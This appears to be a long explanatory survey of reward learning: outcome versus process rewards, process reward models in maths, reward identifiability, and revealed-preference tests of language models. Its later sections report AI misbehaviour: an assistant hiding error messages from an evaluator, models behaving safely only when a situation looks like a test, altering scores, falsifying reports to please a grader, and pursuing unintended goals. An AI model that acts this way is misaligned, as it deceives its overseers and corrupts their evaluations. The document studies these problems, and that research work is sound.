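### What does it cost to get one score instead of many?

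Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out the cost of replacing process rewards with a single score. In their setting, each step reward lies between 0 and 1, so a return can be as large as H. The score can be noisy as long as it is right on average. They use pessimism to find a policy with a regret of at most ε, meaning that its value is within ε of the best. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, this takes about

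H⁴C/ε²

trajectories, where C is the coverage of the best policy. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can manage with fewer than about H⁴/ε², even when C is at most 2. For process rewards, they cite an earlier lower bound of H³/ε². The difference is one factor of H, so a task with 20 steps needs about 20 times as many trajectories. (These powers of H are not comparable with those of Jia and colleagues, who scale the whole return to lie between 0 and 1.)

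The worst case is a chain with one state per step and two actions. A rough calculation explains the fourth power. To keep the total regret below ε, the learner can lose only about ε/H at each step, so it must detect differences of that size between the two actions. A single score can be off by roughly H, and averaging n scores reduces the noise to about H/√n. The noise falls to ε/H when n is about H⁴/ε².

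Much of the data is needed because the scores are noisy. If they were exact returns, H + 1 well-chosen trajectories would be enough to find the best policy in such a chain. The extra factor of H comes from comparing two worst cases, so the difference for a particular task may be larger or smaller.

### When every step has to be right

Adding up step rewards gives partial credit, which many tasks don't allow. For example, a proof fails if one step is false. Ren and Xie model such tasks by giving each step a reward of 0 or 1 and multiplying the rewards, so the score is 1 only if every step is right.

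Suppose a lock has 20 two-position switches and opens only when all of them are set correctly. There are 1,048,576 possible settings, so someone who sets the switches at random opens the lock about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt scores 0, which rules out only one setting.

Ren and Xie prove that for H switches and n random attempts, the expected regret of any method is, in the worst case, at least

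¼ (1 − n · 2^(1−H)).

Getting it below 1/8 takes more than 2^(H−2) attempts. That is about 262,000 for 20 switches, and each further switch doubles it.

The data still cover every step well, because each switch is in the correct position half the time. With a process reward for each switch, one attempt would reveal the whole combination. The lock is hard because its score is not a sum of separate scores for each switch. If the score were the number of correct switches, 21 attempts would be enough, since we could start from any setting and change one switch at a time.

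We can turn the score into a sum by giving the whole reward at the last step and letting the state record all the earlier switches. But C is then about a million, so the problem becomes coverage instead of additivity.

Most real tasks are easier than this lock because the agent producing the data already has some skill. If it has a 97 per cent chance of getting each of 20 steps right, independently of the other steps, it succeeds 54 per cent of the time, so the evaluator can compare many successes with many failures.

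Ren and Xie also give conditions under which scores that are not sums can be learned from a manageable number of trajectories. The conditions require the ratio of the average squared difference in step rewards to the average squared difference in scores to be moderate for every pair of reward functions, along with a similar ratio for planning. In the lock, two combinations can differ at all 20 switches but give different scores on only two of the million settings, so the first ratio is about 10 million. This requirement is stricter than necessary for plain sums. Two shaped versions of a reward function have different step rewards but identical totals, so the ratio is infinite, but this does not prevent learning.

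### An exponential gap with only two steps

Outcome rewards can also fail when the score is a sum and the learner's class of reward functions contains the true one. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that choose which trajectories to try. They construct two-step tasks with known transitions, in which the rewards depend on d unknown numbers. With process rewards, about d²/ε² trajectories are enough for a regret of at most ε, but with outcome rewards, the number needed to reduce regret to 0.1 grows exponentially with d.

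Learning from the outcome is as hard as searching for a hidden direction in d-dimensional space, where each action is a direction that scores zero unless it is close to the hidden one. When d is large, almost all directions are nearly at right angles to the hidden one, so almost every attempt scores zero.

A simple identity shows how two step rewards can add up to such an uninformative score. Let x measure how closely the chosen direction matches the hidden one, minus some threshold. If the first step earns x and the second earns max(0, −x), the total is

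x + max(0, −x) = max(0, x).

With the first reward, the learner sees x after every attempt and can work out the hidden direction by trying about d different ones. The total is zero whenever x is negative, so a zero doesn't show whether the learner was close.

A learner with process rewards can predict the rewards of directions it has never tried, but one that receives only the total reward has to try a direction near the hidden one. The data here lack coverage because no data set of manageable size includes a direction close to every possible one.

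Chen and colleagues prove that outcome rewards are enough when some distribution of states and actions covers every policy well. If returns lie between 0 and 1, their method needs about C H³/ε² trajectories, multiplied by a measure of the complexity of the learner's function classes, where C is the best coverage that any single distribution can achieve. This is within about a factor of H of what a comparable method needs with process rewards.

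The learner must fit the rewards and plan at the same time. If it first fits a reward function and then uses that function to explore, it can get stuck repeating trajectories that never correct its mistakes.

### How far back can a final score reach?

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) considers how much final scores reveal about a single early step. Suppose the agent did this step either well or badly, and everything afterwards works the same way in both cases. Later steps may repair a bad step or spoil a good one, which makes the two cases harder to tell apart by the end.

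Emadi measures this with the χ²-divergence between the two distributions. Telling them apart takes roughly one over this number of samples. If the divergence is Δ² just after the step, and each later step multiplies it by at most η, a number below 1, then k steps later it is at most η^k Δ². Ignoring a factor for the accepted risk of error, the number of scored trajectories must satisfy

n ≥ 1 / (η^k Δ²).

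The number therefore grows exponentially with the distance to the end. Turning the formula round gives the *critical horizon*, the furthest distance from the end at which n scores can reveal whether the agent did a step well:

k ≤ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η).

For η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 trajectories, this is about 47 steps. For η = 0.9, it is about 72. The number of steps grows slowly with more data: at η = 0.85, doubling the number of trajectories adds about four.

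We can get these numbers from a program that is either sound or flawed. Suppose each later edit has a 3.9 per cent chance of breaking a sound program and the same chance of repairing a flawed one, which gives η = 0.85. Doing one early step well instead of badly raises the chance that the program is sound from 50 to 72 per cent, so Δ² is about 0.2. After 47 more edits, that chance is 50.5 per cent if the step was done well and 50 per cent if it was done badly. The pass rate in 10,000 trials typically varies by about half a percentage point through luck, so that many trials can't reliably detect the effect of the early step.

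This seems to conflict with the result of Jia and colleagues, in which the number of trajectories grows only as a power of H. But their learner needs to know the values of policies, while Emadi asks whether one step was right. A choice that changes the pass rate by only half a percentage point matters little, and choices further back matter even less. If the effects of separate steps add up, getting every step beyond the critical horizon wrong would lower the pass rate by about six percentage points in this example, however long the task.

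Emadi's bound also assumes that the learner judges from the final scores alone. A learner that sees the intermediate states can do better, because it can use the last few steps to learn that sound programs pass, and then check directly whether an early step makes the program sound. Telling 72 per cent from 50 per cent takes about 50 trajectories.

Emadi instead argues that the result of Jia and colleagues doesn't apply to deep processes, because C grows exponentially with H in them. This is right when the state contains the whole history, as it does when a language model generates text. But in the sound-or-flawed example, the data can cover both states and every action well, and both results hold.

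When judging early steps does matter, intermediate checks greatly reduce the data needed. In a 50-step process with the same η and Δ², judging the earliest step takes at least 17,000 trajectories from the final score alone, but at least about 290 with one check halfway. Emadi proves that when every step blurs the signal equally, the worst case depends on the longest stretch without a check, and spacing the checks evenly makes that stretch as short as possible.

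Repeated attempts from the same starting point help less than independent attempts, because they tend to succeed or fail together. When Emadi had a language model solve school maths problems, many attempts at the same problem gave about as much information as two independent attempts.

### What do experiments on mathematical reasoning show?

AI developers have compared feedback on outcomes with feedback on steps mainly in mathematics, where checking a final answer takes little work and checking each step takes much more. According to Ren and Xie, Uesato and colleagues compared the two on word problems in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues reported in 2023 that step-by-step supervision can do better on hard problems. Jia and colleagues suggest that any such advantage comes from the algorithms people used, not from a basic lack of information in outcome rewards. The lock and the two-step tasks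 show that this cannot be true in general, but it may be true of some mathematical data.

More recent work tries to train *process reward models*, which score every step of a solution, without paying people to label the steps. A common method is to restart a language model many times from each step and record how often it reaches the right answer. Jia and colleagues warn against using these success rates directly as rewards, because adding them up counts later rewards repeatedly. Suppose one three-step plan earns a reward of 3 at the first step only, and another earns 2 at the last step only. The expected future rewards recorded at each step add up to 3 for the first plan (3 + 0 + 0) and 6 for the second (2 + 2 + 2), so the second plan scores higher even though it earns less.

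The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the average action of some fixed policy in the same state. Using the advantage as the reward provably leaves the best policy unchanged, because it is the original reward after potential shaping, with the fixed policy's value as the potential.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that the success rate after restarting from a step measures the model's chance of solving the problem from there, not whether the step is correct. A correct step therefore scores badly if the model cannot finish the problem. They also reject methods that add or average step scores, because one mistake can ruin a solution that is otherwise right. Emadi makes a similar point about a 100-step process with 99 per cent accuracy at each step. On average 99 steps are right, but all 100 are right only about 37 per cent of the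 time.

Their own method has a model estimate, after each step, the probability pₜ that the solution so far contains an error. It combines these into one prediction for the whole solution,

p̂ = Σ wₜ pₜ, with wₜ proportional to exp(pₜ/α),

and trains the model so that p̂ predicts whether the final answer is wrong. Steps that look more suspicious get more weight. If the three estimates are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, p̂ is 0.52 for α = 1 and 0.87 for α = 0.2, compared with a plain average of 0.37. Simply using the largest estimate didn't work. The model learned to judge only the complete solution and gave the same uninformative estimate after every earlier step, which can be enough to predict the final answer.

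Jia, Fang and colleagues compared six methods using the same 7-billion-parameter model. The benchmark ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score, from 0 to 100, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. In a second test, the trained model picked the best of 8, 32 or 64 solutions that other language models had written for each problem.

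| Method | How it assigns credit to steps | Finding the first error (F1) | Correct answers when picking a solution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImplicitPRM | adds up step scores | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| MathShepherd | restarts from each step | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| SCAN | restarts, with noise reduction | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| OmegaPRM | restarts, guided by a tree search | 30.8 | 46.1 |
| PQM | restarts, then ranks the steps | 38.1 | 52.0 |
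| Weakest link | weights suspicious steps more | 40.2 | 55.2 |

The weakest-link method was the best at finding errors on average. Its lead was larger with the 3-billion-parameter model, where it scored 37.6 against 30.9 for the next best method. But with the larger model, its score fell from 65.7 on school problems to 19.9 on the hardest set, where ImplicitPRM scored 25.1 and PQM 24.5. The method also used more than outcomes, because Jia, Fang and colleagues chose α using part of ProcessBench, which has step labels.

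They acknowledge that their models still lag behind those trained on human step labels. One reason may be that final answers are unreliable evidence about the steps, since a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In another experiment, they replaced the human step labels on each solution with a single label recording whether it contained any error. With the best setting of α, a model trained on these single labels came close to one trained on every step label. This suggests that much of the gap may come from mistakes in the outcome labels rather than from having only one label per solution.

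Methods that were better at finding errors were not always better at picking solutions. The weakest-link method beat SCAN by 11 points at finding errors but by only one point at picking solutions. ImplicitPRM found errors better than MathShepherd but picked worse solutions. Its picks were right slightly less often than a simple majority vote among the answers, which was right 50.2 per cent of the time. To pick the best solution, a model only has to rank complete solutions correctly, which it can do without knowing where the mistakes are.

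## When do objectives that fit the same outcome rewards lead to different behaviour?

Two reward functions that give every trajectory the same return have the same optimal policies in the environment that produced the scores, but their optimal policies may differ once the agent's actions have different effects. Objectives that fit the same scores can also lead to different behaviour without any such change. An evaluator who sees only part of the work may score apparent success as highly as real success, and two aims that always earned the same score in training may require different actions later.

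### When actions lead somewhere new

Suppose that in the program repair example all the reward comes at the last step. We can then use potential shaping to move some of it to the first step, by giving state sA a potential of 5:

| Step | Reward only at the end | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Action a in s1 | 0 | 5 |
| Action b in s1 | 0 | 0 |
| Check in sA | 3 | −2 |
| Submit in sA | 1 | −4 |
| Check in sB | 2 | 2 |
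| Submit in sB | 0 | 0 |

The returns of ac, ad, bc and bd are 3, 1, 2 and 0 in both columns, so scores of complete repairs cannot distinguish the two reward functions.

Now suppose a and b are commands, and a software update swaps what they do. Command a now writes the patch and leads to sB, while b writes the general fix and leads to sA. If reward comes only at the end, choosing b and then checking the result returns 3, while choosing a and then checking returns 2. With the shaped reward, a followed by a check returns 5 + 2 = 7, while b followed by a check returns 0 − 2 = −2. The optimal first action is therefore b under the end-only reward but a under the shaped reward.

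A much smaller shift has the same effect. If the potential of sA is x, then after the swap the best return is 2 + x from a and 3 − x from b, so any x above ½ makes a the better choice. The rewards we started with, 1 for writing the general fix and 2 for checking, correspond to x = 1, so they also make a the better choice after the swap. Before the swap, it made no difference whether the 1 was for giving the command or for the fix it produced.

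If the reward for a step can also depend on the next state, we can attach the 5 to arriving in sA. After the swap, b would then earn it, and b would be optimal under both reward functions. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping of this kind preserves the optimal policies in every environment. But we can't tell from the original scores whether the 5 is for taking a or for arriving in sA, because a always led to sA before the swap.

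### How much can a change of environment undo?

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for *successor-dependent* rewards, R(s, a, s′), which can depend on the state s′ that follows the action. When the next state is random, we can raise the reward for one possible next state and lower it for another without changing the action's expected reward. They call this *S′-redistribution*.

Their theorem compares a training environment, with transition probabilities P₁, to a new one with probabilities P₂. Take any reward function R₁, and choose any number L(s, a) for each state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the two. Then some S′-redistribution R₂ of R₁ has the same expected rewards as R₁ in training, but satisfies

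Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = L(s, a)

in the new environment, for every state and action where the probabilities changed.

For example, suppose an action repairs a program half the time in training and 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Let x be the reward if the repair works and y the reward if it doesn't. If the expected reward in training is 1, we need

0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.6x + 0.4y = L.

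The solution is x = 5L − 4 and y = 6 − 5L. Rewards of 496 and −494 make the action worth 100 in the new environment, and rewards of −504 and 506 make it worth −100. Both pairs average 1 in training. The general proof works the same way. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the two equations always have a solution.

These solutions need extreme rewards, and the theorem assumes no limit on their size. If we know that every reward lies between −M and M, the expected reward in this example can change by at most 0.2M.

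The theorem applies to any data that we could compute from the expected returns of actions, which includes both optimal and noisy policies. We can learn more from exact scores of single trajectories. If the record shows which state followed each action, we can tell from the scores whether a repair that works earns more or less than one that doesn't, so we can no longer shift reward between them. Skalse and colleagues' result on returns, from an earlier section, then implies that the remaining candidates can differ only by potential shaping and in their rewards for steps that never occur in training. They therefore still agree on the best policies if the new environment only changes how often familiar steps occur. If it makes new steps possible, as the swap did, we can't infer the rewards for those steps from the old scores. The theorem still applies when an analyst knows only the average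 score of each policy.

The theorem fails if rewards depend only on the state and action, because there is nothing to redistribute. The expected returns of all actions then identify the reward function completely. A noisy agent's behaviour still leaves potential shaping undetermined, but this gives at most one free number for each state, whereas the theorem allows one for each state and action where the probabilities changed. The swap shows that potential shaping can be enough to reverse a choice. However, under every set of six rewards that fits the four returns, checking the work is still best in both sA and sB after the swap, and only the first action is undetermined.

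### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

An evaluator's limited view can mislead a learner even if the environment never changes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator who compares trajectories without seeing everything that happened. She forms a belief about what she didn't see and tends to choose the trajectory with the higher expected return under that belief. A learner that assumes she saw everything will infer how good each trajectory looks to her, which may differ from how good it is.

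In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can suppress the error messages if the installation fails. The evaluator sees only a log. Suppose a working installation is worth 6, a reported failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. Attempts succeed half the time, and every success appears in the log. If the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80 per cent chance that it never tried, so she values an empty log at −1.

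| Policy | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Install and report errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Don't try | 0 | −1 |

The learner therefore concludes that the assistant should hide errors. Reporting them would look better only if the evaluator thought that more than 80 per cent of empty logs came from hidden failures. Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of the example, and the learner stopped hiding errors at exactly the threshold they had calculated.

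Their main theorem describes what can go wrong in general. Let G be the true return of a trajectory and G_obs the return that the evaluator expects from what she sees. They define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

Suppose the same trajectory always looks the same to the evaluator. Compare a policy that looks best but isn't with a policy that is best but doesn't look it. The theorem states that the policy that looks best must show at least one of two faults:

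- *Deceptive inflation*: the evaluator overestimates it more, on average, and it looks better to her.
- *Overjustification*: the evaluator underestimates it less, on average, but its true value is lower.

The proof uses the fact that how good a policy looks, minus how good it is, equals its average E⁺ minus its average E⁻. The policy that looks best looks better than the other policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for it. Its average E⁺ must therefore be higher or its average E⁻ lower. In our example, hiding errors raises the average overestimation (E⁺) from 0 to 2.

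Overjustification can occur when good work leaves no visible evidence. If a successful installation produces no message, a sceptical evaluator may assume that the assistant did nothing, and the assistant then learns to print a long log that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

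Neither definition involves intentions. An assistant can show deceptive inflation without knowing that an evaluator exists, if training has made it more likely to suppress error messages.

A learner could try to account for what the evaluator can't see. Lang and colleagues prove that a learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly can infer the returns up to an added constant and what they call the *ambiguity*. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that would not alter the return the evaluator expects, whatever she sees.

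Suppose the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, and the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely. Her choices fit a value of 6 for each kind of success. They fit equally well if a success is worth 20 with the messages off and −8 with them on, because the average is also 6. A learner that settled on the second pair of values would go back to hiding errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

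Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which trajectories are better, so the learner could still go wrong even with more comparisons from the same evaluator. Lang and colleagues tested four settings with simulated evaluators. The standard learner chose a suboptimal policy in all four. A learner that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, it still hid errors because of the ambiguity.

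### When two aims earn the same score in training

Two aims may earn the same scores even when the evaluator sees everything. Suppose the tests used in training catch every faulty program. An agent that aims to pass the tests and one that aims to repair the program then earn the same score on every attempt. The two aims lead to different behaviour when the agent meets a program whose tests miss a fault. If the agent first meets such a program after training, the training scores cannot show which aim it has.

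*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues an aim its designers didn't intend. The standard example is the coin game from the introduction, which Højmark and colleagues trace to work by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues in 2022. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the right earned the same reward as collecting the coin.

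More recent experiments have tested which aim an agent learns when several would have earned the same reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object in small mazes. The agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and a penalty of 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. An agent that trains only on red crosses can earn the same rewards by looking for red things, for crosses or for anything that isn't a wall.

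Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of them on a second object, which gave another 96 agents. They put every agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and ran each pair 100 times. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

The agents' choices between objects were surprisingly consistent, given that training had not rewarded consistency. Brown and Young fitted a score to each object, using the logit model that analysts apply to human choices. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, which object an agent would reach more often.

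Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, which agrees with earlier findings about this type of neural network. The rewards did not favour shape, so this preference must have come from how the network learns. After learning to find a second object, agents still valued the features of the first, even if the two objects had none in common. When the objects did share a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Two agents can therefore do equally well at their latest task but choose differently in a new maze because their earlier training differed.

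These preferences were fairly predictable, even though the latest rewards did not constrain them. Brown and Young described each agent with a few numbers, such as how much it valued each feature, and simulated how training would change those numbers. This predicted agents' choices well, including those of agents with types of training history that they had not used to fit the model. They deliberately used simple mazes, and it is not yet known whether such a small model could predict a language model's choices.

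Language models can also learn unintended aims without a drop in their scores. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments with deliberate loopholes. Models trained there learned to act safely only when a situation looked like a test, to overstate their confidence in an answer, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to alter a score they could access. In some cases, the usual performance measure stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common.

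### Can a model learn to pursue the grader's approval?

The designers of the coin game could separate the two aims by moving the coin. Changing the task in this way can't separate what the developers intend from what a good grader rewards, so Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs instead, as in the experiment with promises in the introduction.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure called the *grader gap*. Two copies of a model read invented documents about a feature of the model's output, such as a way of writing loops in code. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers the feature and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The grader gap is how often the first copy's output has the feature minus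 how often the second copy's does.

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always sides with the grader and −100 for one that always sides with the other authority. In the experiment with promises, it was 16 points for the early checkpoint of o3 and 78 for the late one.

Including a second authority rules out some simpler explanations. If the documents said only that the grader likes a certain kind of loop, a model might write more of them because it assumed that users like them too, or because it had just read a lot about them. With two authorities, both copies read about both kinds of loop, and neither copy can satisfy both authorities.

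Højmark and colleagues also measured the gap for three features of coding style in 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap grew between the early and late checkpoints when the grader was one of the two authorities, and changed comparatively little with other graders. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. In a second test of honesty, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

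To check the measure, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it had been trained to please. A version that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

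Some of the o3 checkpoints wrote openly about their graders. One was asked for a random odd number and also given a stray piece of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. It answered 4. But written reasoning doesn't always show when a model is doing what the grader would reward. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but did what it would reward in 39 to 42 per cent.

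*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a first attempt to find the same growth outside the o3 training run, did not find it. It tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's project during a course, on a different model with different training, so it is weak evidence about whether the o3 result is right. It does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more sensitive to its grader.

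### How a trait can spread without earning anything

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, along with any trait that tends to accompany it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures this using the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let s be the level of a trait in each possible attempt, and T its average level across the agent's attempts. Let ω be the number by which one round of training multiplies the probability of an attempt. If the trait level of each attempt is fixed, then

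change in T = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance is positive when attempts with more of the trait tend to gain probability.

Suppose two agents repair programs, and one round of training multiplies the probability of every passing attempt by 1.5 and of every failing attempt by 0.5. They start with different habits:

| Trajectory | Result | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ac (general fix, checked) | pass | 25% | 40% |
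| ad (general fix, unchecked) | fail | 25% | 10% |
| bc (patch, checked) | pass | 25% | 10% |
| bd (patch, unchecked) | fail | 25% | 40% |

Both agents pass half the time before this round and 75 per cent of the time after it. Before the round, both write the general fix half the time. The first agent still does so afterwards, because its general fixes passed no more often than its patches. The second agent's share of general fixes rises to 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 65 per cent. The evaluator did not reward general fixes as such, but this agent usually checked its general fixes and rarely checked its patches, so its general fixes passed more often.

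*Trait Hitchhiking* makes the same point with simulated training runs in which the reward follows the same course but the trait develops differently. Someone who saw only the rewards could not tell these runs apart.

Reward-seeking could spread in this way if models that reason about their graders tend to score well. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers have tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. A framework like this could let researchers check whether a training run favours reward-seeking instead of relying on intuition, but they would still need a way to recognise reward-seeking when it occurs.

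*Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a toy model to predict when training favours reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without it. It hypothesises that more varied training favours reasoning about reward, because working out what the grader rewards can help in every game, while a habit of running to the right helps in only a few. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, if training is varied enough. The variety required roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking multiplies it by about the same factor. Varied training can therefore separate the coin from the right-hand wall and still leave reward-seeking in place, or even encourage it. But this is a prediction from a simple model, and the o3 experiments did not compare training runs with different amounts of variety.

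### Is reward ever the goal?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argued against treating reward as a system's goal. On this view, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever led to a good result. The system may never represent that number, let alone aim to increase it. Turner gives the example of a robot that grabs any rubbish it sees in the centre of its view (quoted at second hand in Betley's 2026 *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). This rule could earn a lot of reward in training. If the designers later rewarded the robot for leaving the rubbish alone, it would keep grabbing it until further training weakened the rule.

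The coin agent and the maze agents fit this view well. Their rewards shaped what they pursued, but they ended up pursuing a direction or a shape. Højmark and colleagues agree that reward doesn't have to become the goal. They cite Turner's point that a model can consistently earn high reward without having any concept of it, and they count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

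Whether a system ever comes to pursue reward, or a grader's approval, is a further question, and the two sides make different predictions about it. If a model has only learned habits that happened to score well, new beliefs about its grader shouldn't change what it does. The late o3 checkpoint behaved very differently when its beliefs changed, so such habits can't fully explain its behaviour. Olmo 3 may be closer to the robot, but a result like that counts against reward-seeking only if the documents changed what the model believed.

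The experiments do not show why a model would care about its grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its own aims. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish the two, because a model with either motive tries to please the grader whenever it expects to be graded. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. A model may also think about graders on coding tasks like those in its training, but not in ordinary conversation, so "reward-seeking" may describe its behaviour in one kind of task and not in another.

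A model that seeks approval only as a means to another goal should stop seeking it once it believes that graders can no longer affect it. Researchers could test this, but they would have to convince the model that graders had lost this power. When they simply told GPT-5.5 that its grader and user wanted different things, it treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

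## What have revealed-preference tests shown about language models?

To run a consumer-choice test on a language model, an experimenter has to invent something for it to buy. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a task that economists had designed for people. The model divides 100 points between two accounts, each with its own rate for converting points into money, and one account, picked at random, pays out.

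The points are the budget, and the bundle is the pair of possible payoffs. If a point is worth 1 in the first account and ½ in the second, a unit of payoff costs 1 point in the first and 2 points in the second. Changing the rates changes the prices, so 25 rounds give 25 choices to check against GARP.

People remember their earlier rounds, but the experimenter decides which earlier rounds a model can see. Wang and colleagues normally asked one question at a time and kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, so a model can stay consistent by repeating the rule it used before. If each question started a new conversation, consistent answers would have to come from the model's training.

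The experimenter also has to decide which options count as the same, as with Maurice's two ways of staying at home. Reordering the accounts or rewording the question leaves the payoffs unchanged, so it should not change the choice. But a model told to act as a retired teacher might reasonably take fewer risks than one told to act as a trader. *Revealed Rationality* recommends assigning one role per batch of questions and testing consistency only within each batch, but counting any inconsistency between paraphrases as a failure.

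### High scores on budget tasks

In 2023, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* reported average efficiency scores above 0.997 for GPT-3.5 in decisions about risk, time, sharing and food. People scored lower on comparable tasks. Wang and colleagues tested four later models and ran the 25 rounds 100 times with each. In their sharing task, the model divides points between itself and another agent.

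| Chooser | Average efficiency, risk | Average efficiency, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People in earlier experiments | 0.881 to 0.980 | 0.860 to 0.967 |

Simulated random choosers scored significantly lower than all four models, so the budgets gave the test some power. But a model can be far from random without weighing anything up. Consider three simple rules for the risk task, with the rates of 1 and ½:

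- Put every point in the account with the better rate, for payoffs of 100 and 0.
- Put 50 points in each account, for payoffs of 50 and 25.
- Make the two payoffs equal, at 33⅓ each.

A model that always maximises the sum of the two payoffs scores exactly 1 on any set of budgets, and so does one that maximises their product or the smaller of the two. A perfect score therefore can't distinguish an investor who ignores risk from one who avoids it entirely. A model can also maximise the product without reading the exchange rates.

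Giving the models a persona, such as an age or an occupation, did not significantly change any efficiency score, although personas did change what the models chose in a separate set of economic games. A model's choices can thus be equally consistent while serving different objectives. However, Wen (2025), cited in *Revealed Rationality*, found that roles such as "biotechnology expert" made GARP violations considerably more common, so the effect of roles on consistency is unsettled.

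The two smaller models, Llama and Qwen, became less consistent when all 25 questions came in one prompt, and also when they had to pick from a list of 21 allocations. The list may explain part of the second effect, because Afriat's theorem assumes that goods are divisible and the list offered only fixed amounts.

These tests all used two goods. *Revealed Rationality* suggests richer problems as a more demanding test, since models can easily answer large numbers of questions. They would need to answer many more, because adding goods without adding purchases makes GARP easier to satisfy by chance, as Crawford and Tian showed.

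### Reading preferences from a model's internal scores

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, answer without reasoning first.

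To produce each piece of text, a language model computes a score for every candidate and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature), which is the logit model from the introduction. The sampling rule guarantees that the random part of choice takes this form, whereas an economist studying people has to assume it. Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly for seven models with published weights, but they still had to assume that the score for the letter A reflects the value of portfolio A.

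The models' choices between portfolios often partly reflected a preference for one answer letter. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models gave one letter more than 95 per cent of the probability on average. Buchanan and Foster therefore asked each question in both orders and used half the difference between the two results.

Suppose the log odds in favour of the first option are 3 when portfolio X comes first and 1 when portfolio Y comes first. The average, 2, is the effect of coming first, and half the difference, 1, is the preference for X after correcting for order. But the model would choose X 95 per cent of the time when X is listed first and only 27 per cent of the time when it is listed second.

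After this correction, the models looked consistent. All twelve favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Cycles among three portfolios were rare. The transitivity score, where 1 means no cycles, was 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and at least 0.957 for the others.

The models did worse on *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on the menu. Adding a third portfolio, worse than the other two, changed the odds between those two in every model. Scores, where 1 means no change, ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.12 would mean the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

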